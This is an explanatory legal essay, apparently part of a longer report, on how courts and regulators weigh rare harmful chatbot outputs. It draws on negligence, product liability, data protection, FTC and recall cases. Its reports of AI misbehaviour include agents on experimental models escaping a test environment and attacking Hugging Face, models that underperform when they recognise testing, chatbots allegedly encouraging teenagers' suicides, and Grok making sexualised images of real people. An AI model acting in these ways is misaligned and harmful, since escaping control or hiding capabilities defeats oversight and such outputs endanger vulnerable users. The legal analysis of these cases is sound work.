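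| Conversations reviewed | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Harm prevented | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Harm prevented per conversation reviewed | 5 cents | $50 |

Even if a company proves it couldn't afford to review every conversation, it may still have been able to afford to review the crisis group. But it would have to find that group first. A classifier that caught all 10,000 crisis conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would send almost 110,000 conversations to reviewers. Reviewing them would cost about $550,000, slightly more than it would save.

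Courts rarely put figures into Hand's formula, and judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. English judges weigh similar considerations. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman in the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. But in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), about an oil spill that caught fire in Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk if it is easy to remove.

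If one company ran 10,000 such cricket grounds, about 2,000 balls a year would land outside them. The risk at each ground and the cost of a higher fence there would not change, but the company could hardly call an injury a freak event. A large chatbot service is in much the same position.

### Defective by design

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. Many states also require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the harm. California, where families have brought many of the cases against OpenAI, lets a claimant use either test. Under California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant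 shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

A low rate of harm doesn't necessarily help the developer under the consumer expectations test. People who use a chatbot every day probably expect some wrong dates and invented references, but they don't expect it to encourage a teenager's suicide. The more reliably the chatbot has behaved, the less they will expect such a response. A general notice that it can make mistakes may lower their expectations about factual accuracy, but it probably wouldn't lead them to expect this kind of harm.

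The alternative design is often a stricter filter, which will also refuse some harmless requests. Suppose it blocks 90% of harmful answers and wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000. If one answer in a million is harmful, the filter refuses about 1,100 harmless requests for every harmful answer it blocks. If a harmful answer does $10,000 of harm on average, the filter is worth having only if a needless refusal costs the user less than about $9. Most needless refusals probably cost less than that, since the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a nurse who can't find out a drug's maximum safe dose may lose much more. In the crisis group, where one conversation in 100 turns harmful, the same filter would block about nine harmful answers for each needless refusal. An expert who proposes a safer design should therefore also give its false refusal rate, ideally for the group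 it would protect.

A later version of a model may show that a safer design was possible. OpenAI's update to GPT-5, for example, cut failures on its self-harm test from 23% to 9%. But in American federal courts, Rule 407 bars evidence of later improvements as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A judge can admit such evidence if the company disputes that the improvement was feasible.

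A designer also has to allow for foreseeable misuse. At the rate OpenAI estimated, a service with a billion weekly users has 1.5 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if its terms of use forbid conversations about self-harm, the developer can't plausibly call them unforeseeable. A user who spends days defeating the safeguards to get a shocking answer has a much weaker claim.

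### When four complaints were too few and 373 might not be

Courts have long dealt with rare injuries from ordinary products, most often in cases about allergic reactions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a seller should warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers wouldn't generally know of the danger or that the ingredient is there. The *Restatement* gives no percentage for "substantial", but the number can be smaller when the reaction is more severe.

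Two deodorant cases show that the complaint rate alone may not determine whether a manufacturer is liable. In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), the manufacturer had sold about 82 million jars and received 373 complaints of skin trouble, or 4.5 per million. A federal appeals court held that such a small proportion didn't by itself rule out a duty to warn, and sent the case back. In *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink* (1964), the manufacturer had received four complaints from about 600,000 sales, or 6.7 per million, and a New York court rejected the claim. The rate was higher in the case the claimant lost, but a manufacturer can learn much more from 373 complaints than from four. Most people with a rash never write to the company, so neither rate measures how often the deodorants caused rashes.

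A product that is safe for nearly everyone may be dangerous for people in crisis, as it may be for allergic consumers. Allergy cases are mostly about warnings because the ingredient is useful to everyone else. But while someone who knows about an allergy can read the label and avoid the product, a person who is becoming delusional may not realise that a warning applies to them. A chatbot can also treat one user differently from another, so its design may matter more than its warnings.

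### Pacemakers and artificial hips

European law uses one test for all products. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice applied this test to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Some devices in each group had a potentially fatal fault, but nobody could tell which ones while they were inside patients. German health insurers sued for the cost of replacing them. The manufacturer argued that the insurers had to prove the fault in each particular device.

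The court disagreed, holding that if devices in a group have a potential defect, a national court can treat the whole group as defective without proof about the individual device. It stressed that these patients were particularly vulnerable and entitled to expect a very high level of safety. The pacemakers were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal, according to the English High Court's later judgment in *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018). That ratio doesn't give the absolute risk. If one normal pacemaker in 10,000 failed, about one in 500 of these would have, and almost every patient would still have had a working device.

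It is easy to prove that a chatbot belongs to the group, because everyone who uses a version under the same settings uses the same model. It is harder to show that its risk is abnormal. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) describe the ruling as limited to life-sustaining devices, though they discuss whether national courts might extend it. A general-purpose chatbot is very different from a pacemaker, but one that a company sells as a therapist for teenagers is somewhat closer, since the court considered the needs of the intended users.

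Even then, a person who had received no harmful answer would need to have suffered some other loss to make a claim. The insurers had paid for operations after the manufacturer recommended replacing the pacemakers. For the defibrillators, it had recommended only turning off a magnetic switch, and the court left the German judges to decide whether that was enough. In *Don't skip a beat*, Sanchez-Graells criticises this link between the manufacturer's advice and its liability, and warns that manufacturers may pass the extra costs on to patients. A similar rule for AI could give a developer a reason to play down a problem.

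*Gee* concerned metal-on-metal artificial hips, which shed tiny particles as their parts rub together. In a small minority of patients, the particles provoke an immune reaction that damages the tissue around the joint. The 312 claimants argued mainly that this tendency was itself a defect. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected the argument because it would make every metal-on-metal hip defective. All artificial hips eventually wear out if the patient lives long enough, and even penicillin can kill someone with an allergy. A known risk of normal use becomes a defect only if it exceeds the level the public is entitled to expect.

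DePuy's barrister gave the example of a drug that carries a 1% risk of stroke when taken alone and an 80% risk when taken with another drug. The judge agreed that the defect would be whatever raises the risk, which in this example is that patients can't safely take the two drugs together. By the same reasoning, a chatbot isn't defective merely because it can produce a harmful answer. If its safeguards weaken after several hundred messages, the claimant should identify that weakening as the defect and measure how much it raises the risk.

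The claimants also argued that the hips failed more often than other types. According to the British Orthopaedic Association (2018), the court found that 10–14% of the existing generation of implants needed replacement surgery within ten years. The public was entitled to expect that the new hip would be no more likely to fail than the metal-and-plastic type it was meant to improve on. After a four-month trial, the judge could not conclude that the new hip's risk was materially greater, and the claimants lost. So a failure rate of more than one in ten could be acceptable for a new hip because that rate was normal for existing ones.

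The right comparison for a chatbot is less clear. Another company's chatbot is the obvious choice, but without a chatbot a worried teenager might have used a search engine, called a helpline or spoken to nobody. Comparing rare outputs also requires very large samples. Suppose one model gives harmful answers in one conversation per million and another in two per million. In a million conversations from each, experts would expect to find one and two harmful answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 12 million conversations from each, with roughly 12 and 24 harmful answers, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Chatbot developers have no shared record of harmful answers to draw on, unlike hip surgeons in England and Wales, who have a national register of operations.

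### One false accusation in Georgia

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the leading American decision on a false statement by a chatbot. In 2023, a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been "defrauding and embezzling funds", as the ABA Journal reports. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason decided the case for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, for three independent reasons.

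One ground for the ruling was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The output contained warnings, contradictions and other red flags, according to *Defamation in the AI Age* by the law firm Haynes Boone. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", and that it had repeatedly warned the journalist of this. OpenAI's openness about errors therefore helped its defence.

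Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued in effect that OpenAI was careless to offer a model it knew made mistakes. The judge thought that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault, and Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, as a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. Knowing that a model makes errors doesn't mean knowing that a particular statement is false. Finally, Walters hadn't shown that he suffered any damage.

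The court decided Walters v. OpenAI without an estimate of how often ChatGPT made the false accusation against Mark Walters. The journalist who received the accusation didn't believe it, so even a high rate might not have changed the result. Jake Moffatt also received a single false answer, from Air Canada's chatbot, but he won his case because he had believed the answer and lost money, and Air Canada offered no evidence of the care it had taken. The Walters judgment is from a county trial court and doesn't bind other courts. It also gives little guidance on cases where the user is sixteen and trusts the chatbot.

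### Months of messages in *Raine* and *Garcia*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, citing months of his ChatGPT conversations. They allege that ChatGPT's messages mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as his did, and that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT's replies had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

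Neither side's count measures how often the chatbot gave harmful answers. A message that mentions suicide may be urging the user to call a crisis line, and a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous advice in the next. The flags may matter more than either count. If the allegation is right, negligence depends on the risk to a user whose messages the system had flagged hundreds of times, which is presumably far higher than the risk to the average user. The company could also have intervened in that one account without changing the service for anyone else.

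Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at fourteen after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Her complaint quoted a character that urged him to "come home" shortly before his death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a claimant only has to allege facts that would support a claim if they were true, so Garcia didn't have to say how often the app caused harm. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court decided whether the app was defective.

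*Raine* doesn't appear to have reached a verdict either. OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son died, filed one of them. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

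This kind of repetition makes it harder for a company to blame a single chance output. But the 32 mentions aren't independent failures, because a theme tends to recur once it has entered a conversation. That tendency may help a claimant more than the number of mentions does, since it suggests a fault in how the product handles long conversations.

### Unpredictable but foreseeable

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state is suing under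 its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state also alleges that OpenAI knows its models "do not behave predictably". Harm from such models can still be foreseeable, because a company can foresee a kind of accident without knowing when it will happen. For example, a zoo can't predict which day a tiger will try to escape, which is a reason to build a good fence.

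OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The state doesn't give the number of test runs, so the count isn't a rate, but it might be enough to show that the company knew of the danger. The dates of these incidents matter more for foreseeability, because only those before the attack could have warned OpenAI about it. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

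Florida sued OpenAI in June on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT is prone to dangerous errors that the company "actively downplayed" (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If a state can prove that a company misled people about a risk, a low rate of harm is only a partial defense.

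### Europe's new definition of a defect

The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, any ability the product has to keep learning after release, cybersecurity requirements and the needs of the intended users. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse that can be expected from children.

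Under the new rules, a manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise from updates, or from missing security updates, while it controls the software. A substantially changed product can count as a new one, so a major update could bring an older chatbot under the rules. The preamble also adopts the approach of *Boston Scientific*, so a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. However, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by showing that a newer model gives fewer harmful answers.

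The Directive still doesn't set a maximum rate, and it doesn't cover every kind of loss. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or personal data. Someone falsely accused, as in *Walters*, would have to sue for defamation. The new rules on disclosure and presumptions may help claimants who can't otherwise prove a defect.

Developers may also argue that a dangerous answer is only information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the EU Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new Directive likewise says that information isn't a product. A claimant could reply that a columnist wrote the horseradish tip, whereas the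 chatbot's answer was produced by software, which is a product. That seems the better reading, but no court has tested it under the new Directive.

### "Some error is unavoidable"

Developers can fairly say that nobody knows how to build a useful language model that never gives a harmful answer. American law has long allowed for products with unavoidable dangers. The standard example, from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, is the early rabies vaccine, which could have very serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. A maker of such a product isn't strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives proper warnings. The reasoning in *Gee* also helps developers, since the public can't expect a product to be free of a risk that comes with its normal use.

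But even if some errors are unavoidable, a particular one may not be. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted that perfection is "impossible" but called Adam Raine's death "avoidable", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Henderson and colleagues find no perfect technical fix for harmful outputs, but several ways to reduce the risk. The comparison with the rabies vaccine is also generous to developers, because the patient had no other hope, whereas a chatbot can decline to discuss suicide methods and still help with homework.

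Showing that every laboratory has the same problem is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned their crews, but few tugs carried them at the time. Judge Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Competitors' practices are still useful evidence of what is possible and what it costs.

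Some people would make developers pay even for errors they couldn't have prevented, because the company earns money from every conversation and can spread the cost, while the injured user can't. In the earlier example, full compensation would cost one cent per conversation, plus the cost of handling the claims. The objection is that developers don't collect most of the benefit when a chatbot gives someone good medical advice. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might have their chatbots refuse all medical questions, and some users would be worse off. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements.

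A developer that argues its model's remaining errors were unavoidable should be able to support the claim with records. These could show which precautions it tested, how much each one reduced harmful answers, and how many more harmless requests the model then refused. If the developer never measured these things, a court has little reason to accept the argument.

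## How do regulators treat low rates and test results?

The woman with the lost chat may never prove that a chatbot told her to take a dangerous dose, but a regulator with the same test results doesn't need that proof to demand a fix. If the model names the dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers, more people will get that answer next year, and the regulator can act without knowing who they will be.

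A court in a private lawsuit considers one person's past loss, while a regulator can act on the risk to everyone who will use the product. The objections to bare statistics are therefore much weaker here, because nobody has to use a percentage to show what caused a particular accident. But nearly every product harms somebody, so a regulator needs a rule for deciding when the risk is too high, and none of the rules below sets a maximum rate.

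| Rule | Threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The chance of getting anyone's personal data out of the model is more than "insignificant" | Extraction tests, training methods, the developer's records |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Risks that the developer can't justify as acceptable; any serious incident | Tests that try hard to bring out dangerous abilities; incident reports |
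| US law on unfair practices | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Injuries, or a significant risk of them |
| US law on deceptive practices | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | The company's statements, compared with its data |
| US vehicle recalls | A "significant number of failures" in normal use | Reports of failures |

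### "Insignificant" for every person in the training data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people who can be identified, but not to anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, its developer can distribute it without having to comply with the GDPR. If it doesn't, the developer can still distribute it, but needs a legal basis for using the personal data in it and must respect people's rights over that data.

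The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it through prompts, intentionally or not, must be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

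An elicited output is much stronger evidence under the EDPB's test than it was in the Getty case. Getty's copied captions failed because nobody could show that ordinary users typed them, but under the EDPB's test it is enough that somebody might reasonably be expected to try. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which covers all kinds of data, cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify people, since motives are hard to assess and can change. It also doesn't count a contract that forbids identification as a legal prohibition, so a developer couldn't rely on its terms of use alone. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the guidelines may still change.

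The likelihood should be "insignificant in reality", in the draft's words, but it doesn't have to be zero. It could be insignificant because, for instance, identifying someone would take disproportionate effort. Suppose a model gives a private person's real phone number once in a million samples, and each sample costs a tenth of a cent. Getting the number would cost $1,000 on average, which a determined stalker might pay. But the stalker would also have to recognise it among the invented numbers in the other answers. A one-in-a-million chance would be more worrying for information that is easy to check.

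The strictest part of the test is that the likelihood must be insignificant for *any* person whose data the developer used. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) points out that a single public figure's data could therefore prevent the whole model from counting as anonymous. A low average does not satisfy the test, since a model that has memorised little overall can still contain nearly all of one text, as Llama did with *1984*.

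Random testing can't prove that a model won't reveal anyone's information. Suppose the training data covers 10 million people, and the developer tries to extract information about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without success. By the rule of three, the model could still reveal information about as many as 10,000 people, or 0.1%. The EDPB adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

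A developer therefore needs other evidence, and the EDPB specifically mentions training methods such as differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. The limit applies to everyone, including people whose data nobody tried to extract, but the noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Authorities should also check who tested the model, when and how. If the records don't let them confirm that the protection works, they can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Missing test records therefore hurt the developer here, while in a lawsuit they often hurt the claimant, who usually has to prove the case.

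### Hard tests and fast reports

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses one. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

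The Code calls for strong elicitation, meaning testers should try hard to bring out what a model can do. They may need to give it tools and extra computing time, improve the prompts or train it further. They should at least match what realistic misusers could achieve, and guard against the model performing worse because it recognises that it is being tested.

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous task in 1 of 10,000 ordinary attempts, but in 1 of 5 once a skilled person has improved the prompt. Testers would miss this behavior 98% of the time with 200 ordinary prompts, but only about 1% of the time with 20 attempts using the improved prompt.

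The Code doesn't set a maximum failure rate for models. Each company has to define its own levels of risk, explain which it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin. This gives companies flexibility, but two companies with the same test results could reach different conclusions, and the Commission would have to judge whether their reasoning was good enough.

A company's duty to report an incident depends on the harm and not on the rate, so it must report a death even if the answer linked to it appears only once in a billion conversations. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other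 serious harm. It must report if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible.

Such reports can alert a regulator to a pattern that no single company can see. But like evidence of similar accidents in a lawsuit, they don't give a rate unless the companies also report how much people use their models.

The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. They will matter mostly later, because in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main requirements for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

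### Unfair, deceptive or both?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including those of AI companies. How much a low rate of harmful outputs matters depends on whether the case is about unfairness or deception. Unfairness requires substantial injury, which under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness can be a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm. Deception requires a misleading statement or omission that is likely to affect consumers' decisions, even if no one is injured.

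The FTC applied both tests to a very rare accident in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had sold about 1.3 million petrol tractors that could spray hot fuel if someone opened the tank at the wrong moment. Over some 40 years, the fuel had burned about a dozen people, or about nine per million tractors, and one of them died. The FTC didn't consider the company's silence deceptive, partly because tractors with such a small risk were still fit for ordinary use. But it found that failing to warn users adequately was unfair, because the injuries were severe, farmers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

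The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that very rarely gives a suicidal user dangerous advice. The FTC would have to show that users couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh that injury. If the practice is the failure to fix one known weakness, the company couldn't rely on the benefits of the whole chatbot.

A company can also deceive people by advertising a rate that is accurate only for a different kind of use. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the detector for academic writing and that it was only 53% accurate on general text. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake if it advertised a safety rate measured in short conversations to people likely to have long ones.

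In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

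The FTC can issue a subpoena without accusing a company of breaking the law, and long before it has enough evidence for a case. A single striking incident may therefore be enough to start an inquiry, even if it is far too little to win a case. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, affected other organisations more than customers. If the FTC brings a case over these incidents, it may find it easier to argue that a company misled customers about its safeguards than that it injured those customers.

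### How many broken wheels are enough?

US courts have had to decide how many failures justify a recall. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) concerned wheels on pickup trucks from the 1960–65 model years. Some of the wheels broke suddenly, and the government wanted General Motors (GM) to tell owners that the wheels were defective. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with large campers.

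The government had sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels, or about 0.05% of the roughly 810,000 that GM had fitted. Its statistician projected that statements from all the owners known to have reported failures would have described 1,503 broken wheels, or about 0.19%. The true number was probably higher, because the projection covered only owners the government already knew about.

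The court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The number has to be more than trivial but "normally will not be a substantial percentage" of the parts produced. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. A wheel that breaks at speed can kill people, so a small percentage may be enough. The government doesn't have to explain why a part failed if the part was designed to last as long as the truck.

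Recall law covers vehicles and their equipment. It doesn't cover chatbots, but this approach would suit them well because developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. A regulator could compare a model's rate of dangerous answers with the rates of similar models without waiting for an explanation.

The appeals court also decided that failures from foreseeable misuse count, but that a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the misuse was gross and unforeseeable. This ruling fell between the lower court's view that the cause of the failures didn't matter and GM's view that only failures in trucks used as instructed should count. A GM vice-president had called a 15% overload reasonable, but the judges thought GM couldn't have foreseen that anyone would load one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, even if a few owners did.

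GM's own plate on each truck complicated its defence because it gave a maximum total weight of 7,500 pounds, although the limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. The court sent the case back for a trial on what GM should have foreseen. An AI company may have a similar problem if it advertises a chatbot as a companion and then describes hours of emotional conversation as misuse.

GM had also sent owners letters about the danger of overloading. The court held that these weren't adequate notice of a defect, partly because GM didn't admit in them that there was one. By the same reasoning, a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes would be a poor substitute for telling users that its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

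A later case shows the limits of counting failures. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government failed to prove that a brake defect made certain GM cars skid. The judges contrasted the case with the earlier one, in which "the record abounded with broken wheels". A broken wheel is itself a failure of the wheel, but a car can skid because of ice or a driver's mistake. A logged answer that recommends a dangerous dose is closer to a broken wheel because the log records the failure itself, while a user's breakdown after months of conversations could, like a skid, have other causes.

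### Reports too few for statistics

In a case about investors, the US Supreme Court rejected a general rule that a few complaints mean nothing until they are statistically significant, meaning too numerous for chance to be a likely explanation. Companies sometimes argue for that rule. The company in the case, Matrixx Initiatives, sold a cold remedy called Zicam. It had heard from doctors and researchers about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, but didn't tell investors. In February 2004, after a television report, its shares fell about 24% in a day, from $13.05 to $9.94 (prices from the National Law Review).

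The investors sued for fraud, and Matrixx replied that it didn't have to disclose reports that weren't statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices let the lawsuit continue. They noted that doctors and regulators often act without statistically significant data, so reasonable investors might too. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, courts must instead consider the "source, content, and context" of the reports.

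If regulators acted on rare harms only when the evidence was statistically significant, they would often have to wait until many people were hurt. A trial with 1,000 users would usually miss an injury that affects one user in 10,000.

But reports can also be coincidental. Colds sometimes damage people's sense of smell, and among millions of users some would lose it anyway. Matrixx warned that disclosing every report would flood investors with unreliable information. The Court agreed that reports alone aren't enough and required "something more", as Brecher notes in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Here, the reports came from medical professionals, and earlier research had linked zinc, an ingredient of the spray, to the same injury.

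The judgment concerned what investors had a right to know, and it didn't decide whether Zicam caused the injuries. In 2009, more than 130 reports of such injuries led the US Food and Drug Administration to tell people to stop using the nasal products.

A regulator has good reason to investigate if several doctors who don't know one another describe the same unusual delusion in patients who have spent weeks talking to one chatbot. A hundred anonymous posts that copy a viral story may be weaker evidence. The case may also apply directly to AI companies that sell shares. Curi reports that Anthropic received the FTC's demand for testimony on the day of its pitch to investors.

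### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

In the winter of 2025–26, X users could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Requests such as "put her in a bikini" were enough, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). On 22 January 2026, the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published an estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had made.

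The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children. To estimate totals, the CCDH multiplied its counts by about 231, the number of posted images for each one sampled. The counts and estimates below come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the ranges are calculated from them.

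| | In the sample | Estimated total | 95% range from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000–28,400 |

The sampling error is about 1% for the larger category and about 20% for images of children. Both estimates are given to far more digits than their precision justifies.

Classification errors could matter more for images of children. If the AI had wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be errors, and at 1 in 200, nearly all would be. Even a careful person checking by hand can only judge whether someone looks under 18.

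The estimate also doesn't measure how many of the images were illegal. The CCDH did not assess whether the people in them had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the images of adults may therefore have been lawful, but consent is no defence for sexual images of children.

Two other counts support the general picture. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, had staff check a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. heise online's *Two to three million sexualized deepfakes generated by Grok* describes this figure as cautious. The estimate is lower than the CCDH's partly because it excludes men and children. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000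 images from the last week of December and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

Bouchaud also found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, about four times the CCDH's share for children. The 2% includes eighteen-year-olds and isn't limited to sexualised images, so the two results don't conflict. Multiplying it by 4.6 million gives about 92,000 images of young-looking people, not of sexualised children.

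Whichever count is used, this output was not rare. One image in 200 is about 4,000 times the rate at which OpenAI's expert found copied news articles in ChatGPT conversations. xAI couldn't plausibly blame adversarial prompting, because users asked in plain words and the feature readily complied.

X at first emphasised users' responsibility. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero." His statement came before the CCDH's estimate and doesn't strictly contradict it, because a sexualised image need not show nudity.

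X restricted the feature the same day. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it would block certain other images in countries where they are illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The CCDH didn't sample images from the app, so its estimate doesn't cover everything Grok produced.

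Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, ten days before the CCDH published its estimate. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk that people in Britain would see illegal content and took suitable steps to protect them. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app creates images, because the Act doesn't cover every chatbot. The UK's data protection regulator began its own investigation in February.

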